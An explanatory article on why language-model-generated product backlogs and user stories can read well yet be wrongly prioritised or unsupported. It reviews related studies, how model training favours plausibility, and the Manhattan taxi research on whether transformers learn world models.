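# Why AI-generated product backlogs can sound reasonable and still be wrong: plausibility and correctness in language-model planning

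## What a product backlog is and the ways it can be wrong

A product backlog is a list of the work a team might do on a product, ordered from most to least important. Software teams keep one for almost anything they maintain and take their next piece of work from the top. Traditionally, a product manager writes the list, or a "product owner" in teams that use the Scrum working method. Language models can now draft it. *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026), a study of the software company XITASO, describes product owners who give a tool a spreadsheet, screenshots or a specification document and get back a large set of backlog items in one step. Several of them reported dramatic time savings.

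A list like that can easily be plausible, meaning that it seems right to a competent reader who has not tested it. A plan is correct if the team can carry it out and if doing so serves the stated goal at least as well as the alternatives would. Readers can't easily tell whether a plausible backlog is correct, because most of the facts they would need, such as what customers do and where the business loses money, are not in it. Zaiats, Mykhalyk and colleagues, in *Methods for integrating large language models into requirements management in agile methodologies*, count plausible but false output among the main risks of using a model for this work, since an error at this stage can pass through design and testing before anybody notices it.

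### Stories, acceptance criteria and order

The Scrum.org page *What is a Product Backlog?* describes the backlog as "emergent", meaning that the team keeps changing it as it learns. It includes new features, bug fixes, security work, experiments and research tasks. Mountain Goat Software, which trains such teams, stresses that the lower entries are options that nobody has promised to build. Entries near the top need detail because work on them is about to start, but detail further down is often wasted because those entries may change or disappear.

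Many entries take the form of a user story, a single sentence on the pattern "As a (person), I want (feature) so that (reason)". The pattern originated at the British company Connextra in 2001, according to Agile Alliance's *User Story Template*. In an example from the British government's guide *Writing user stories*, a UK resident wants to get onto the electoral register in order to vote. According to the guide, the reason is the most important part of the sentence, and a writer who struggles to supply one should reconsider whether anyone needs the feature.

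Each story has acceptance criteria, the conditions that must hold before the team counts the story as finished. For voter registration, the user must know how to register online and where to send the paper form. According to *Creating better acceptance criteria for user stories* (2015), a post from the team behind the identity service GOV.UK Verify, developers use the criteria to know when to stop, testers to know how to test, and product owners to know what to expect.

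Someone then has to put the stories in order. Many teams rank them by dividing each item's expected benefit by the effort of building it. Jeff Gothelf (2026), in *How to prioritize your backlog when effort is no longer the constraint*, points out that both numbers are guesses. Mountain Goat Software's guide lists other considerations, including urgency, risk, what the team would learn, and the cost of delay, and concludes that no formula removes the need for judgment. The order matters because the team cannot do everything, so giving one item higher priority pushes another down the list.

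### A gym app that is losing subscribers

The following example is invented. A company sells an app for booking gym classes, members pay by monthly subscription, and too many of them are leaving. The product owner describes the app to a language model and asks for a backlog that will slow the losses. The model proposes five items, in this order:

1. As a member, I want personalised class recommendations so that I keep finding classes I enjoy.
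2. As a member, I want an alert when a place opens in a full class so that I can take it.
3. As a member, I want to see my attendance streak so that I stay motivated.
4. As a member, I want the app to retry my card after a failed payment so that I keep my subscription.
5. As a member, I want to invite a friend at a discount so that we can train together.

Each item has clear acceptance criteria, and few experienced readers would object to any of them. But the company has billing data that the model never saw. Of the last 1,000 subscribers it lost, 600 left because a card payment failed and the app closed their account, not because they had decided to quit. The backlog ranks the item that addresses failed payments, the largest cause of the losses, fourth out of five.

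The model included the right item and worded it well, but it put the items in the wrong order. A reader who has only the list cannot see this mistake.

### Five questions about an item

"Is this a good backlog item?" runs together several questions that need different evidence:

- Is it well written?
- Can the team build it?
- Does it fit the other items?
- Do users need it?
- Does it belong at this place in the order?

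You can judge how well a story is written just by reading it. The usual checklist is Bill Wake's INVEST (2003), under which a good story is independent, negotiable, valuable, estimable, small and testable. A language model can apply such a checklist too. The tool in *DeepQuali* (2026) gives a model a story and the INVEST criteria, then hands the resulting evaluation back to the model and asks whether the story is ready to implement. That last prompt contains the evaluation but no evidence about the product's users, so a "yes" means that the story reads as ready. Wake's "valuable" means valuable to the customer, but a reader can confirm only that the story names a benefit. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues, 2026) classes subtler properties, such as a clear rationale and unambiguous language, as semantic, but these are also properties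 of the wording.

A careful reader can tell from an item's text if it is impossible to build or too vague to estimate. Otherwise, whether the team can build it depends on the existing code and on the people, and Wake notes that what is easy to estimate varies with a team's experience. The card-retry item depends largely on what the company's payment provider allows, and the story does not mention the provider. Gothelf argues that whether a team can build an item now matters less, because a capable engineer with AI tools can build a working version of a feature in an afternoon. But card payments involve at least two of the exceptions Gothelf makes: integration work, compliance reviews and anything that touches production data.

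Reading the backlog also reveals only some problems with fit. A reader can find duplicates, contradictions and missing groundwork, such as an alert for full classes with no item for tracking when a class is full. But they can't tell from the list alone whether an item conflicts with another team's plans or with old code that two of the features share.

Claims about what users need, such as "so that I stay motivated", are different because only evidence about people can support them. Mike Cohn of Mountain Goat Software makes this point while demonstrating how to draft a backlog for an imaginary valet parking product with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He still calls it imperative to interview, survey and observe the real users.

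Comparing a model's backlog items with a list written by people can't settle whether the items are right, because the list may be incomplete. *How Well Can AI Generate Backlogs from App Mockups?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by having it write backlog items from pictures of planned app screens and scoring them against a reference list. The teams judged up to 26% of the items first marked as false positives to be useful, which means the list had gaps. Their judgment is better evidence than a mismatch with the list, but it came from developers reading the items and is weaker than evidence from users.

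An item's place in the order is the hardest thing to judge, because it depends on everything else the team could do in the same weeks, including work nobody has written down. Class recommendations might do well on all the other questions, and members might like them, but putting them first would still leave card payments failing while the team built them. In *Product Risk Taxonomy*, Marty Cagan sorts the risks of a product idea into value to the customer, usability, feasibility and viability for the business. He made viability a separate heading after seeing team after team concentrate on what customers would love and gloss over what the business needed. Retrying failed card payments is the sort of item such teams could miss, since hardly any member would ask for it in an interview.

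### Built as specified, or worth building

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In NASA's account, verification means proving that a product complies with every "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation means showing that it does its job in the intended environment, under realistic conditions and for typical users. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with summarizing the difference in 1984 as two questions, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

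Sources define these terms differently, though. Teaching slides from UC Irvine reproduce the formal definitions in Boehm's article, which define validation as evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements. NASA would call that verification. Software built to a mistaken requirement would pass such a check. NASA's definition of validation is the useful one for a backlog, because the requirements themselves are in doubt.

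Suppose the gym company builds the recommendations. The acceptance criteria require that a member with five past bookings sees three suggested classes, none of them full, and that the suggestions load within two seconds. Automated tests confirm all of this, so verification has succeeded, but subscribers may keep leaving at the same rate as before.

The tests in that story are a verifier, a procedure outside the model that accepts or rejects its output. A verifier needs a specification, a statement of what counts as success that is exact enough to check against. Acceptance criteria can serve as one for a single item. The nearest equivalent for the whole backlog is "fewer subscribers leave", which can't be checked from the list alone. Writing a backlog is therefore an open-ended task, meaning that it has no complete specification and that success depends on facts or judgments the request does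 not contain. NASA advises validating early and often, on models and prototypes, while it is still easy to change direction.

### How a language model comes to write the list

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the request and the text written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces the five gym stories. Current models often write out their reasoning at length before answering, and many can search the web or query a database, but they produce the reasoning and the queries the same way.

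The probabilities come from training, which has three main stages. Developers start by training the model to predict text. They take a passage of T tokens, written x₁ to x_T, and compute a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the sum runs over all T positions. A position adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts θ to lower the average over an enormous body of text.

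This stage rewards the model for predicting what people wrote. If articles about keeping app subscribers mention personalisation more often than card retries, personalisation becomes the more likely continuation in similar text. The formula has no term for whether the advice worked. A model may still learn more than phrasing, because learning something about how payments work makes text about payments easier to predict. Researchers disagree about how far prediction produces a world model, which is a representation of how things stand and how actions change them. A world model can be used to work out the results of a plan before acting.

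Preference training comes next. People, or other AI models, read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. In a common version of the method, developers use these choices to train a reward model r, which gives any answer a score, with the loss

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the request, y⁺ the answer the judge chose and y⁻ the one the judge rejected. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the other. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

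In this kind of training, a model is rewarded when a judge approves of its answer. If the judge can check the answer, approval tends to follow the truth. But suppose a judge who has not seen a gym's billing data compares two backlogs for it, one that puts recommendations first and one that puts retrying failed card payments first. The judge can only go by clarity, completeness and agreement with what sensible people say about why subscribers leave. Training on such judgments almost by definition teaches the model to produce plausible backlogs.

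The remaining stage uses verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a verifier accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for any other. The verifier might compare a number with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or run a program against its tests. The program's reward then depends only on whether it passes, not on how elegant a reader would find it.

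This stage is more closely tied to correctness than the other two, though only as the specification narrowly defines it. Nobody has a verifier for the gym backlog. The true result would arrive only once, months later, and the season, the prices and a rival's advertising would also have affected it. A program could check that every item follows the "As a member" pattern, but that would reward only wording. Some developers have a judge grade open-ended answers against a written checklist, which makes approval more systematic but still doesn't test outcomes. Training on code and mathematics may also help indirectly, because a model that has learned to check its assumptions might, before ranking anything, ask the product owner why people leave.

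### What the model lacked

When a list like the gym backlog goes wrong, "the model didn't understand the business" could mean that the model lacked any of at least three things, each with a different remedy.

A backlog can be wrong because the model lacks facts about the company. The model was not told that 600 of the 1,000 lost subscribers left because of failed payments, and even a very skilled model could not have worked out that figure from general knowledge. A human consultant with the same short brief would have had the same problem. General knowledge does offer a base rate, which is how often something happens across similar cases. A model might have learned that subscription businesses commonly lose customers to failed payments. That would be a reason to move the item up the backlog or ask about it, but not to assume that failed payments accounted for 60% of this company's lost subscribers.

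A team can easily supply missing facts by giving the model the billing data or access to the database. *Is Your Product Backlog Ready for the AI Agents?* (2026), a Scrum trainer's article, therefore overstates its case when it claims that an AI developer given an ordinary user story will fail for lack of business context. The article is right, though, that people fill the gaps in a short story from casual conversations and knowledge of the field, and a model given only the written story lacks those conversations. Wake relays a similar remark by the programmer Ron Jeffries, that a story consists of the written card, the conversation around it and the tests that confirm it.

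Even if the model has the data, it still needs a way to predict what users will do. Retrying a payment works when the account was short of money on Monday and has enough on Friday, but it usually doesn't help when the card has expired. If retries rescued a third of the 600, the company would keep 200 subscribers. If better recommendations won over one in ten of the 400 who chose to leave, it would keep 40. But if nearly all of the 600 had expired cards, retries might rescue only 30, and the best item would be a message asking for new card details, which is not on the list. The billing records could show which cards had expired, but not how many people would answer the message or stay for better recommendations, because none of that has happened yet.

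Finally, the model lacks feedback from acting on its plans. The company could run an A/B test, switching on card retries for a randomly chosen half of its subscribers and comparing how many leave from each half. The result would correct a wrong prediction, whether a person or a model had made it. A model that writes a backlog in a single reply gets no such correction, because its part is over before anyone builds anything. Gothelf assumes that some of a backlog's ranking will be wrong, and proposes building first the things that will teach the team most and that it can easily undo. Card retries do well on both counts, because the effect would show in the billing data and the team can switch them off again. An AI agent with access to the release tools and billing records could even run the test itself, though it would still have to wait for the next round of monthly payments.

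## User stories written by language models

Several research groups have compared user stories written by language models with stories written by people, and the models' stories often score as well or better. Most of these comparisons cover only the text, and few cover whether a story is worth building.

### Interviews about a summer camp

Quattrocchi and colleagues started from an earlier experiment in which 30 students played analysts planning software for a summer camp. A researcher played the customer and answered questions using 53 existing user stories for such a system, which the students never saw. Each student interviewed the customer for 15 minutes, looked through their notes for gaps, came back for another 15 minutes and then wrote 50 to 60 stories.

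In the new version, language models played both the analysts and the customer. The team used ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, so the results describe older models. For each model, 30 copies worked as analysts and another played the customer, with the 53 reference stories in its prompt. The analysts asked questions in two rounds, as the students had, and each wrote about 50 stories. In total, they wrote 13,958 stories, compared with 1,530 from the students.

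The researchers then measured coverage, the share of the reference stories that a set of new stories matches. They used an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. For a set of new stories X and a set Y to compare it with,

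Coverage(X, Y) = 100 × (number of stories y in Y with cos(x, y) ≥ c for at least one x in X) / (number of stories in Y)

where c is the threshold for a match. To choose c, three people read pairs of stories without seeing the scores and decided whether the two meant the same thing. They accepted 29 of the 40 pairs that scored 0.8 or more, and 19 of the 20 that scored 0.85 or more. The researchers report coverage at both thresholds.

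Diversity uses the same calculation to compare analysts with each other. For each pair of analysts, it is 100 − Coverage(X, Y) for their stories at c = 0.8, averaged over all 435 pairs of the 30 analysts. A high figure means that two analysts who questioned the same customer wrote mostly different stories.

The table gives the results in percent. "Rejected" is the share of stories that failed at least one of five quality criteria.

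| Author of the stories | Coverage, c = 0.8 | Coverage, c = 0.85 | Diversity | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96 | 89 | 44 | 48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 96 | 85 | 55 | 17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91 | 77 | 49 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81 | 64 | 66 | 19 |
| Grok Beta | 81 | 43 | 75 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79 | 49 | 56 | 33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77 | 51 | 53 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 75 | 43 | 62 | 63 |
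| GPT-3.5 | 74 | 38 | 48 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 17 | 73 | 22 |
| Students | 53 | 15 | 99 | 15 |

Every model covered more of the reference stories than the students did, and every model's analysts repeated one another far more.

### What coverage measures

The researchers seem to have pooled all the stories from each model to calculate coverage, rather than averaging over 30 separate analysts. Each coverage figure is a whole number of stories out of 53 (51 for the best models and 28 for the students), and an average would rarely come out so evenly. If the stories were pooled, Claude 3 Opus needed 30 interviews and 1,481 stories to match those 51. A product owner who ran a single interview would get about 50 stories and probably lower coverage.

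Wording may explain part of the gap between models and students. The model playing the customer could repeat phrases from the reference stories, and the analysts could copy them into their own, whereas the students were listening to a person talk. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut the students' matches from 28 to 8, but Claude 3 Opus's only from 51 to 45. When the researchers were choosing the threshold, their readers accepted 5 of the 80 pairs that scored below 0.8 as matches, so the measure misses some stories that express the same need in different words. Differences in phrasing therefore probably account for some of the students' 99% diversity, which would otherwise mean that two students who had questioned the same customer had almost no story in common.

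The 53 reference stories also come from a public, widely used dataset, which the models may have seen in training. The researchers think this is unlikely to matter because models seldom memorise small datasets, but they did not test whether the models had memorised this one.

Even at face value, high coverage means only that the analysts drew out and recorded needs the customer already knew about. That is part of an analyst's job, but if nobody at the gym company had looked at the billing data, a perfect interview with the owner would not have revealed that failed payments caused most of the losses. Nobody in the experiment judged whether any of the stories, including the 53 in the reference set, were worth building. Students got no credit for good ideas the customer had missed.

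*Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) summarizes the study as finding coverage similar to that of human authors. A reader of that summary alone could easily take it to mean coverage of what users need. The experiment also provides little evidence about interviews with real customers, who forget things and contradict themselves. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), which presents a test environment for models' interviewing skills, calls the subject underexplored.

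### Why stories failed

Quattrocchi and colleagues assessed quality with the Quality User Story (QUS) framework, a list of 13 criteria. Some concern form, such as whether a story names a user and contains only one request. The program AQUSA checks these formal criteria automatically. It found faults in 2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stories and 56% of Claude 3 Sonnet's, most often because a story joined two requests with "and".

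Other criteria concern meaning. The researchers used five of them:

- The story describes a specific feature.
- It gives a clear reason for wanting the feature.
- It states a problem without dictating the solution.
- Its language is clear.
- It does not contradict itself.

Claude 3 Opus marked every story, including its own, from 1 to 3 on each criterion, and a 1 on any criterion counted as a rejection. It rejected 9% of the reference stories, 15% of the students' stories, and between 17% and 77% of the models' stories, depending on the model. The models did well on clear language and consistency, where most of them scored higher than the students.

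The stories usually fell short on the reason criterion. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.25 on it, while the students averaged 2.68. For the average to be that low, at least three-quarters of GPT-3.5's stories must have received the lowest mark, which accounts for nearly all of its rejections. A story gets a 1 if it gives no reason and a 3 if it states one explicitly, for instance in a clause beginning "so that". The reason does not have to be true, so all five gym stories would get full marks on this criterion.

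A better prompt can largely fix a fault like this. In a later test on app reviews, about half of GPT-3.5's stories did not follow the standard "As a, I want, so that" pattern when the prompt contained no examples, but almost all did when it contained two. The high rejection rates in the summer-camp study are therefore better evidence of how those models handled a template in 2024 than of whether they understood summer camps.

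How well a user story is written can reveal little about whether its meaning is sound. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stories had the fewest faults of form, and an AI-text detector rated them slightly less likely to be machine-written than the students' stories, but a third of Claude's stories still failed on meaning.

### Models as graders

The researchers checked the models' marks against people's before using Claude 3 Opus to mark nearly 14,000 stories. Three of the researchers marked 153 stories without knowing who had written them, discussed their disagreements and wrote their reasoning into a codebook. The ten models then marked the same stories.

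The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often two graders agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of stories and chance alone would produce 60%, kappa is 0.75. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Agreement between pairs of human graders averaged between 0.74 and 0.78. With the codebook in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus reached 0.87, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.62. These scores don't show that Claude 3 Opus graded better than a person, because the human figures describe the graders before they settled their disagreements, while the models' marks were compared with the settled version. The codebook also grew out of discussing those same 153 stories. But Claude 3 Opus scored 0.81 without it, so the codebook explains only part of the model's agreement.

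In all of these figures, a 2 and a 3 count as the same. They show that people and models mostly agree on which stories are unacceptable, which is easier to judge than which acceptable story is better.

People agree less when they grade without shared rules. For *DeepQuali*, the GPT-4o tool that applies the INVEST checklist, two experts at each of two companies marked five stories from their own projects. Their marks correlated weakly to moderately, at 0.40 in one company and 0.50 in the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The experts also pointed out that nobody can judge whether a story is independent without seeing the rest of the backlog. With so few stories, the exact figures are unreliable, but agreement with experts seems a loose standard for a grading tool unless the experts agree with each other.

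### Students and professionals

In *A Large Language Model as a Support Tool for User Story Creation*, Garcia, Figueiredo and colleagues had 28 undergraduates in Brazil write user stories and usage scenarios for two invented products, one with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and one without. The students took an average of 6 minutes with ChatGPT and 12 without. Two professors gave the work done with ChatGPT an average mark of 8.8 out of 10, against 7.0 for the rest, but found it more generic, and different students handed in similar answers.

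The marking scheme shows how those findings fit together. A student got 10 for meeting all the task's stated requirements, 5 for meeting some and 0 for meeting none, so a generic story that fills in every part of the template can get full marks. The professors' agreement was also low, with a kappa of 0.295, and the researchers averaged their marks. Random disagreement tends to blur a difference between two groups rather than create one, so ChatGPT's lead may well be real. But it is hard to say what the marks measured if two specialists applied such a simple scale so differently.

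Professionals may save less time. In *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification*, Pasquale, Ragone and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 at the consulting company Fincons in the summer of 2024. They gave the models summaries of the presentations and meeting minutes that the company's analysts had used to plan part of a product for managing film and television rights. The analyst who had written the original documents estimated that such drafts would save 10% to 15% of the time. She found the stories coherent but said they listed features without specifying what to build. Unlike the students in Brazil, who could stop once the text was finished, she had to hand hers to developers.

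AQUSA found faults of form in 37% of the analysts' stories, 10% of GPT-4o's and 7% of Llama 3's. The order reversed for meaning, where 16% of the analysts' stories were rejected, compared with 20% of GPT-4o's and 29% of Llama 3's. These percentages come from very few stories. The analysts had 3 of 19 rejected and GPT-4o had 4 of 20, so their rates are nearly equal.

All three models missed some of the same stories, which the analysts had written from knowledge that was not in the documents. A model that could question the analysts might have recovered some of these stories.

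A model has also scored slightly higher than experienced practitioners. In *From Reviews to Requirements* (Sakib, Akhand and colleagues, 2026), three older models turned 1,000 reviews of health apps into user stories, and two experienced practitioners did the same for 200 reviews. Three professionals then rated stories based on the same 100 reviews, without knowing who had written which. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 4.53 and the practitioners 4.39, and the model led on readability, ease of understanding, precision and technical content. The lead is small, since individual ratings typically varied by 0.6 or 0.7 around the average.

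Sakib and colleagues also report that the models did worse on independence and uniqueness, according to a separate program trained to grade stories. That evidence is weaker than it looks because the program graded one story at a time, and a story's uniqueness depends on the others. Repetition is still a reasonable concern, since a model that writes one story per review will write the same story many times if many people complain about the same thing.

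Starting from reviews provides some evidence about users, which the summer-camp experiment lacked. A review shows that at least one person cared enough to write, but not how many others share the complaint or what fixing it would be worth. The raters did not try to judge either.

### Tidying an existing backlog

Removing duplicates is a narrower job, and most of the evidence needed is in the text itself. *GenAI-Enabled Backlog Grooming in Agile Software Projects* (Oftebro, Nguyen-Duc and Kemell, 2025) presents a tool for this part of grooming, the regular tidying of a backlog. The tool finds similar items by comparing embeddings, as in the coverage measure, and GPT-4o suggests which to merge or delete.

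Five experienced managers tested the tool on a sample backlog with 41 known duplicate pairs. Those working by hand found 7 to 12 pairs in about 25 minutes. With the tool, testers found 12 to 21 pairs in 11 to 20 minutes, and the average time per pair fell by 45%. The study's main claim of 100% precision means that every pair they marked as a duplicate was one.

The testers deserve much of the credit for that figure. On its own, the tool found 35 of the 41 pairs but also raised 8 false alarms, and the testers rejected every false alarm they saw. They also stopped long before finding all the pairs, so the tool alone found more duplicates than any person using it. For this job, it might make sense to let the tool produce its full list and have a person check each suggestion.

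### Giving the model more context

Giving the model more of the missing information helps up to a point. *How Well Can AI Generate Backlogs from App Mockups?* tested adding a short description of each app's technology to the pictures of its screens. With the description, GPT-4o reproduced 52% of the teams' server-side tasks, up from 34%. In some projects, however, the description made the results worse. One team had planned a simple function for sorting products, but the model proposed building server connections for it when given the description.

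Marcos, Rodriguez and Garrido (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence for Teaching User Stories*, gave ChatGPT course exercises first on their own, then with the theory of user stories, then with solved examples, and finally with both. The stories came closest to the instructors' solutions in form and detail when ChatGPT had both the theory and the examples. With the solved examples, it also proposed useful stories that the instructors had left out.

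It also invented more business rules as the context grew. An invented rule can make a story more plausible but less correct. Suppose a model adds a rule to the gym backlog that members can cancel up to two hours before a class. The rule makes the story easier to test, which meets one of the INVEST criteria, and it reads like something the owner decided, so a developer might build it without asking.

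ChatGPT kept leaving out a check that the user had logged in, even where the exercise explicitly required one. *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (2026) describes a related weakness in earlier tests of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and open models, whose acceptance criteria mostly followed the required syntax but poorly covered what should happen when something goes wrong. Readers can overlook such omissions because the text that is there looks right.

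### Newer models, and whether a story is worth building

Most of these results come from models that are at least two years old, and newer ones may well be free of the faults of form. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to rewrite software requirements, which are statements of what a system must do. These are the most recent models in any study described here, though both companies have since released stronger ones. Ten practitioners in Thailand each ranked three versions of the same ten requirements without knowing the source of each version. They ranked GPT-5.4's version first 74 times out of 100, Gemini's 25 times and the original once.

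The models won overwhelmingly on wording, but the tool's design shows that wording isn't enough to judge every characteristic of a requirement. The tool grades each requirement on nine characteristics from an international standard. Six of them, such as being unambiguous, can be judged from the sentence. The other three are whether the requirement is correct (meaning only that it accurately represents the need it came from), feasible and necessary. The tool labels these three "undetermined" unless the user uploads project documents. That is a sensible default, but few product owners would expect it from a chatbot, because chatbots readily label stories necessary or unnecessary.

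Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, came closer to asking what is worth building. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the transcripts of twelve real interviews at the cybersecurity company eSentire. The model first had to list the needs people had stated, and the researchers tried four settings of its randomness on the same transcripts. At the best setting, it found all the stated needs, although about a quarter of the items it listed were not stated needs. The other three settings did worse, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on new transcripts than the best result suggests.

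Next, the model received a list of the company's software tools and had to suggest useful automations that nobody had asked for. According to one interview, team leads manually reviewed recorded calls, which took two hours a month for each analyst they supervised. The model proposed using the company's own chatbot to transcribe and screen the calls automatically, and estimated that this would save 30 to 60 minutes.

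Two of the company's experts, neither of them an author of the paper, rated such suggestions on a scale from "would take longer than doing the task by hand" to "would save significant time". On average, they judged 75% of the suggestions likely to save time or provide useful automation. This is better evidence of value than a score for clear writing, because the experts knew the work and the model had facts about the company. The ratings are still forecasts, and the scale compares each automation only with doing the task by hand, not with the other work the team could do.

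## The Manhattan taxi experiment: does a text predictor hold a model of the world?

Predicting whether an automation will save anyone time takes a world model, since the answer depends on what happens after a team builds it. A backlog gives little sign of whether the language model behind it had one, because nobody has a complete and correct account of a business to compare the backlog with. A map is such an account of a street network, so Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models to predict taxi directions in Manhattan and checked whether the models had learned the streets.

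### Learning Manhattan from directions

New York's taxi commission publishes where each ride began and ended. The researchers computed routes between those points on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a line of text that gave the start, the destination and then a compass direction for each move.

The researchers made three sets of routes: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and routes that wandered at random. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on each set to predict the next token. The models were trained on no other text. The random set alone had 91 million routes, and the largest models had 1.5 billion parameters.

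The models did very well by the usual measures. They produced a legal route 96% to 99% of the time when given a start and destination that were not in the training data. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. At nearly every step of the test rides, the turn each model rated most likely was legal.

The researchers then drew the map that the models' routes implied. Their program started from the real intersections and added a false street only when it could not fit a route to the real streets. The map for the model trained on random routes still had streets pointing in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers also drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one.

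### Two tests on a town of nine intersections

A predictor can get its next turns right and still imply a wrong map. In an invented town, for example, all the streets are one-way, running north or east, and a park blocks the way from point 5 to point 8.

```
7 → 8 → 9
↑       ↑
4 → 5 → 6
↑   ↑   ↑
1 → 2 → 3
```

Every ride goes from 1 to 9 in four moves. The only legal routes are EENN, ENEN, NEEN and NNEE.

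The predictor gives each possible move a probability, and a move counts as accepted if its probability is above 1%. Suppose the predictor is right everywhere except on rides that begin by going north. Just after the first move east on such a ride, it gives E a probability of 95% and N 5%. The taxi is then at 5 or 8, and it cannot go north from either.

The next-turn test measures how often the predictor's most likely move is legal. Across the four routes, that move is legal at all 16 steps, so the predictor scores 100%.

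The compression test takes two routes to the same intersection and compares the continuations the predictor accepts after each. EN and NE both lead to 5, where the only way on is east. The predictor accepts only E after EN, but it accepts both E and N after NE. This implies a street from 5 to 8 that exists only when the taxi arrives by NE, which is impossible on any real map.

The distinction test takes routes to two different intersections and checks whether the predictor separates them. Intersections 2 and 4 look the same at first, since a taxi can go north or east from either. But EN is legal from 2, while from 4 it runs into the park. NEN takes a taxi from 2 to 9, while from 4 it leads out of town. Together, EN and NEN form the boundary B, the continuations that are legal from 2 but fail from 4 at their last move. The test computes

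recall = (continuations in B accepted from 2 and rejected from 4) / (continuations in B)

The invented predictor accepts both continuations from both places, so its recall is 0 out of 2. A corresponding precision score measures what share of the differences a predictor implies are real.

Both tests draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. When such a machine is in its smallest form, any two different states can be told apart by some continuation, but that continuation may be long, so a test that looks only one move ahead can miss it.

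### Fragile when forced off the route

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models could recover from detours. At each move, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The table gives the results in percent.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
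|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, street lengths altered | 100 | 5 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random | 100 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The three models score the same on the next-turn test but differ enormously on the detours. Random wandering passes through far more of the situations a lost taxi gets into than efficient routes do. The researchers found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games scored well on both tests and kept playing legally after forced moves, but one trained on championship games failed at once.

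The researchers also tested eight language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further statements could be true. It scored only 21% on this measure, called compression, and no model scored above 53%. These models are old, and the result is best read as an example of how high accuracy and low consistency can coexist.

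### The September 2026 reanalysis

A driver with a perfect map will still attempt impossible turns if he is wrong about which corner he is on. A model's outputs alone don't show whether it has a bad map or has lost track of its position, so Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the large model trained on random routes. They conclude that it contains a highly faithful map of Manhattan but often misuses it.

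At every step, each of the model's 48 layers produces a list of 1,600 numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over many visits to each intersection to get its typical pattern. On new rides, they could read the taxi's position from the numbers. For 99.6% of intersections, the reading was right at least 90% of the time.

The model might not use a pattern just because the pattern can be read, so the researchers edited it. In rides that were one move from the destination, they subtracted the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection and added the pattern for another, from which a different move would finish the ride. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the right move for the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and it did so only 8% of the time when the researchers added patterns for random intersections.

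The model also represents the streets, though less cleanly. In 99.4% of cases, an intersection's pattern alone was enough to determine exactly which moves were legal there. To find out whether the model also represents where each street leads, the researchers inserted an intersection's pattern, fed in a move and recorded which other pattern grew most. The correct neighbour's pattern grew most for 77% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93%. In another test, a simple readout identified the correct neighbour 89% of the time at intersections it had not been fitted on.

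The model also has a pattern that represents the direction of the destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. Removing it left more than 99% of moves legal but cut the share of the longest trips that reached the destination from 94% to 23%, so making legal moves and reaching a destination are separate abilities in this model.

The routes implied such a strange map because the patterns for 4,516 intersections share a small part of the available space and therefore overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become stronger, and the model makes a move that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the true one. Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns.

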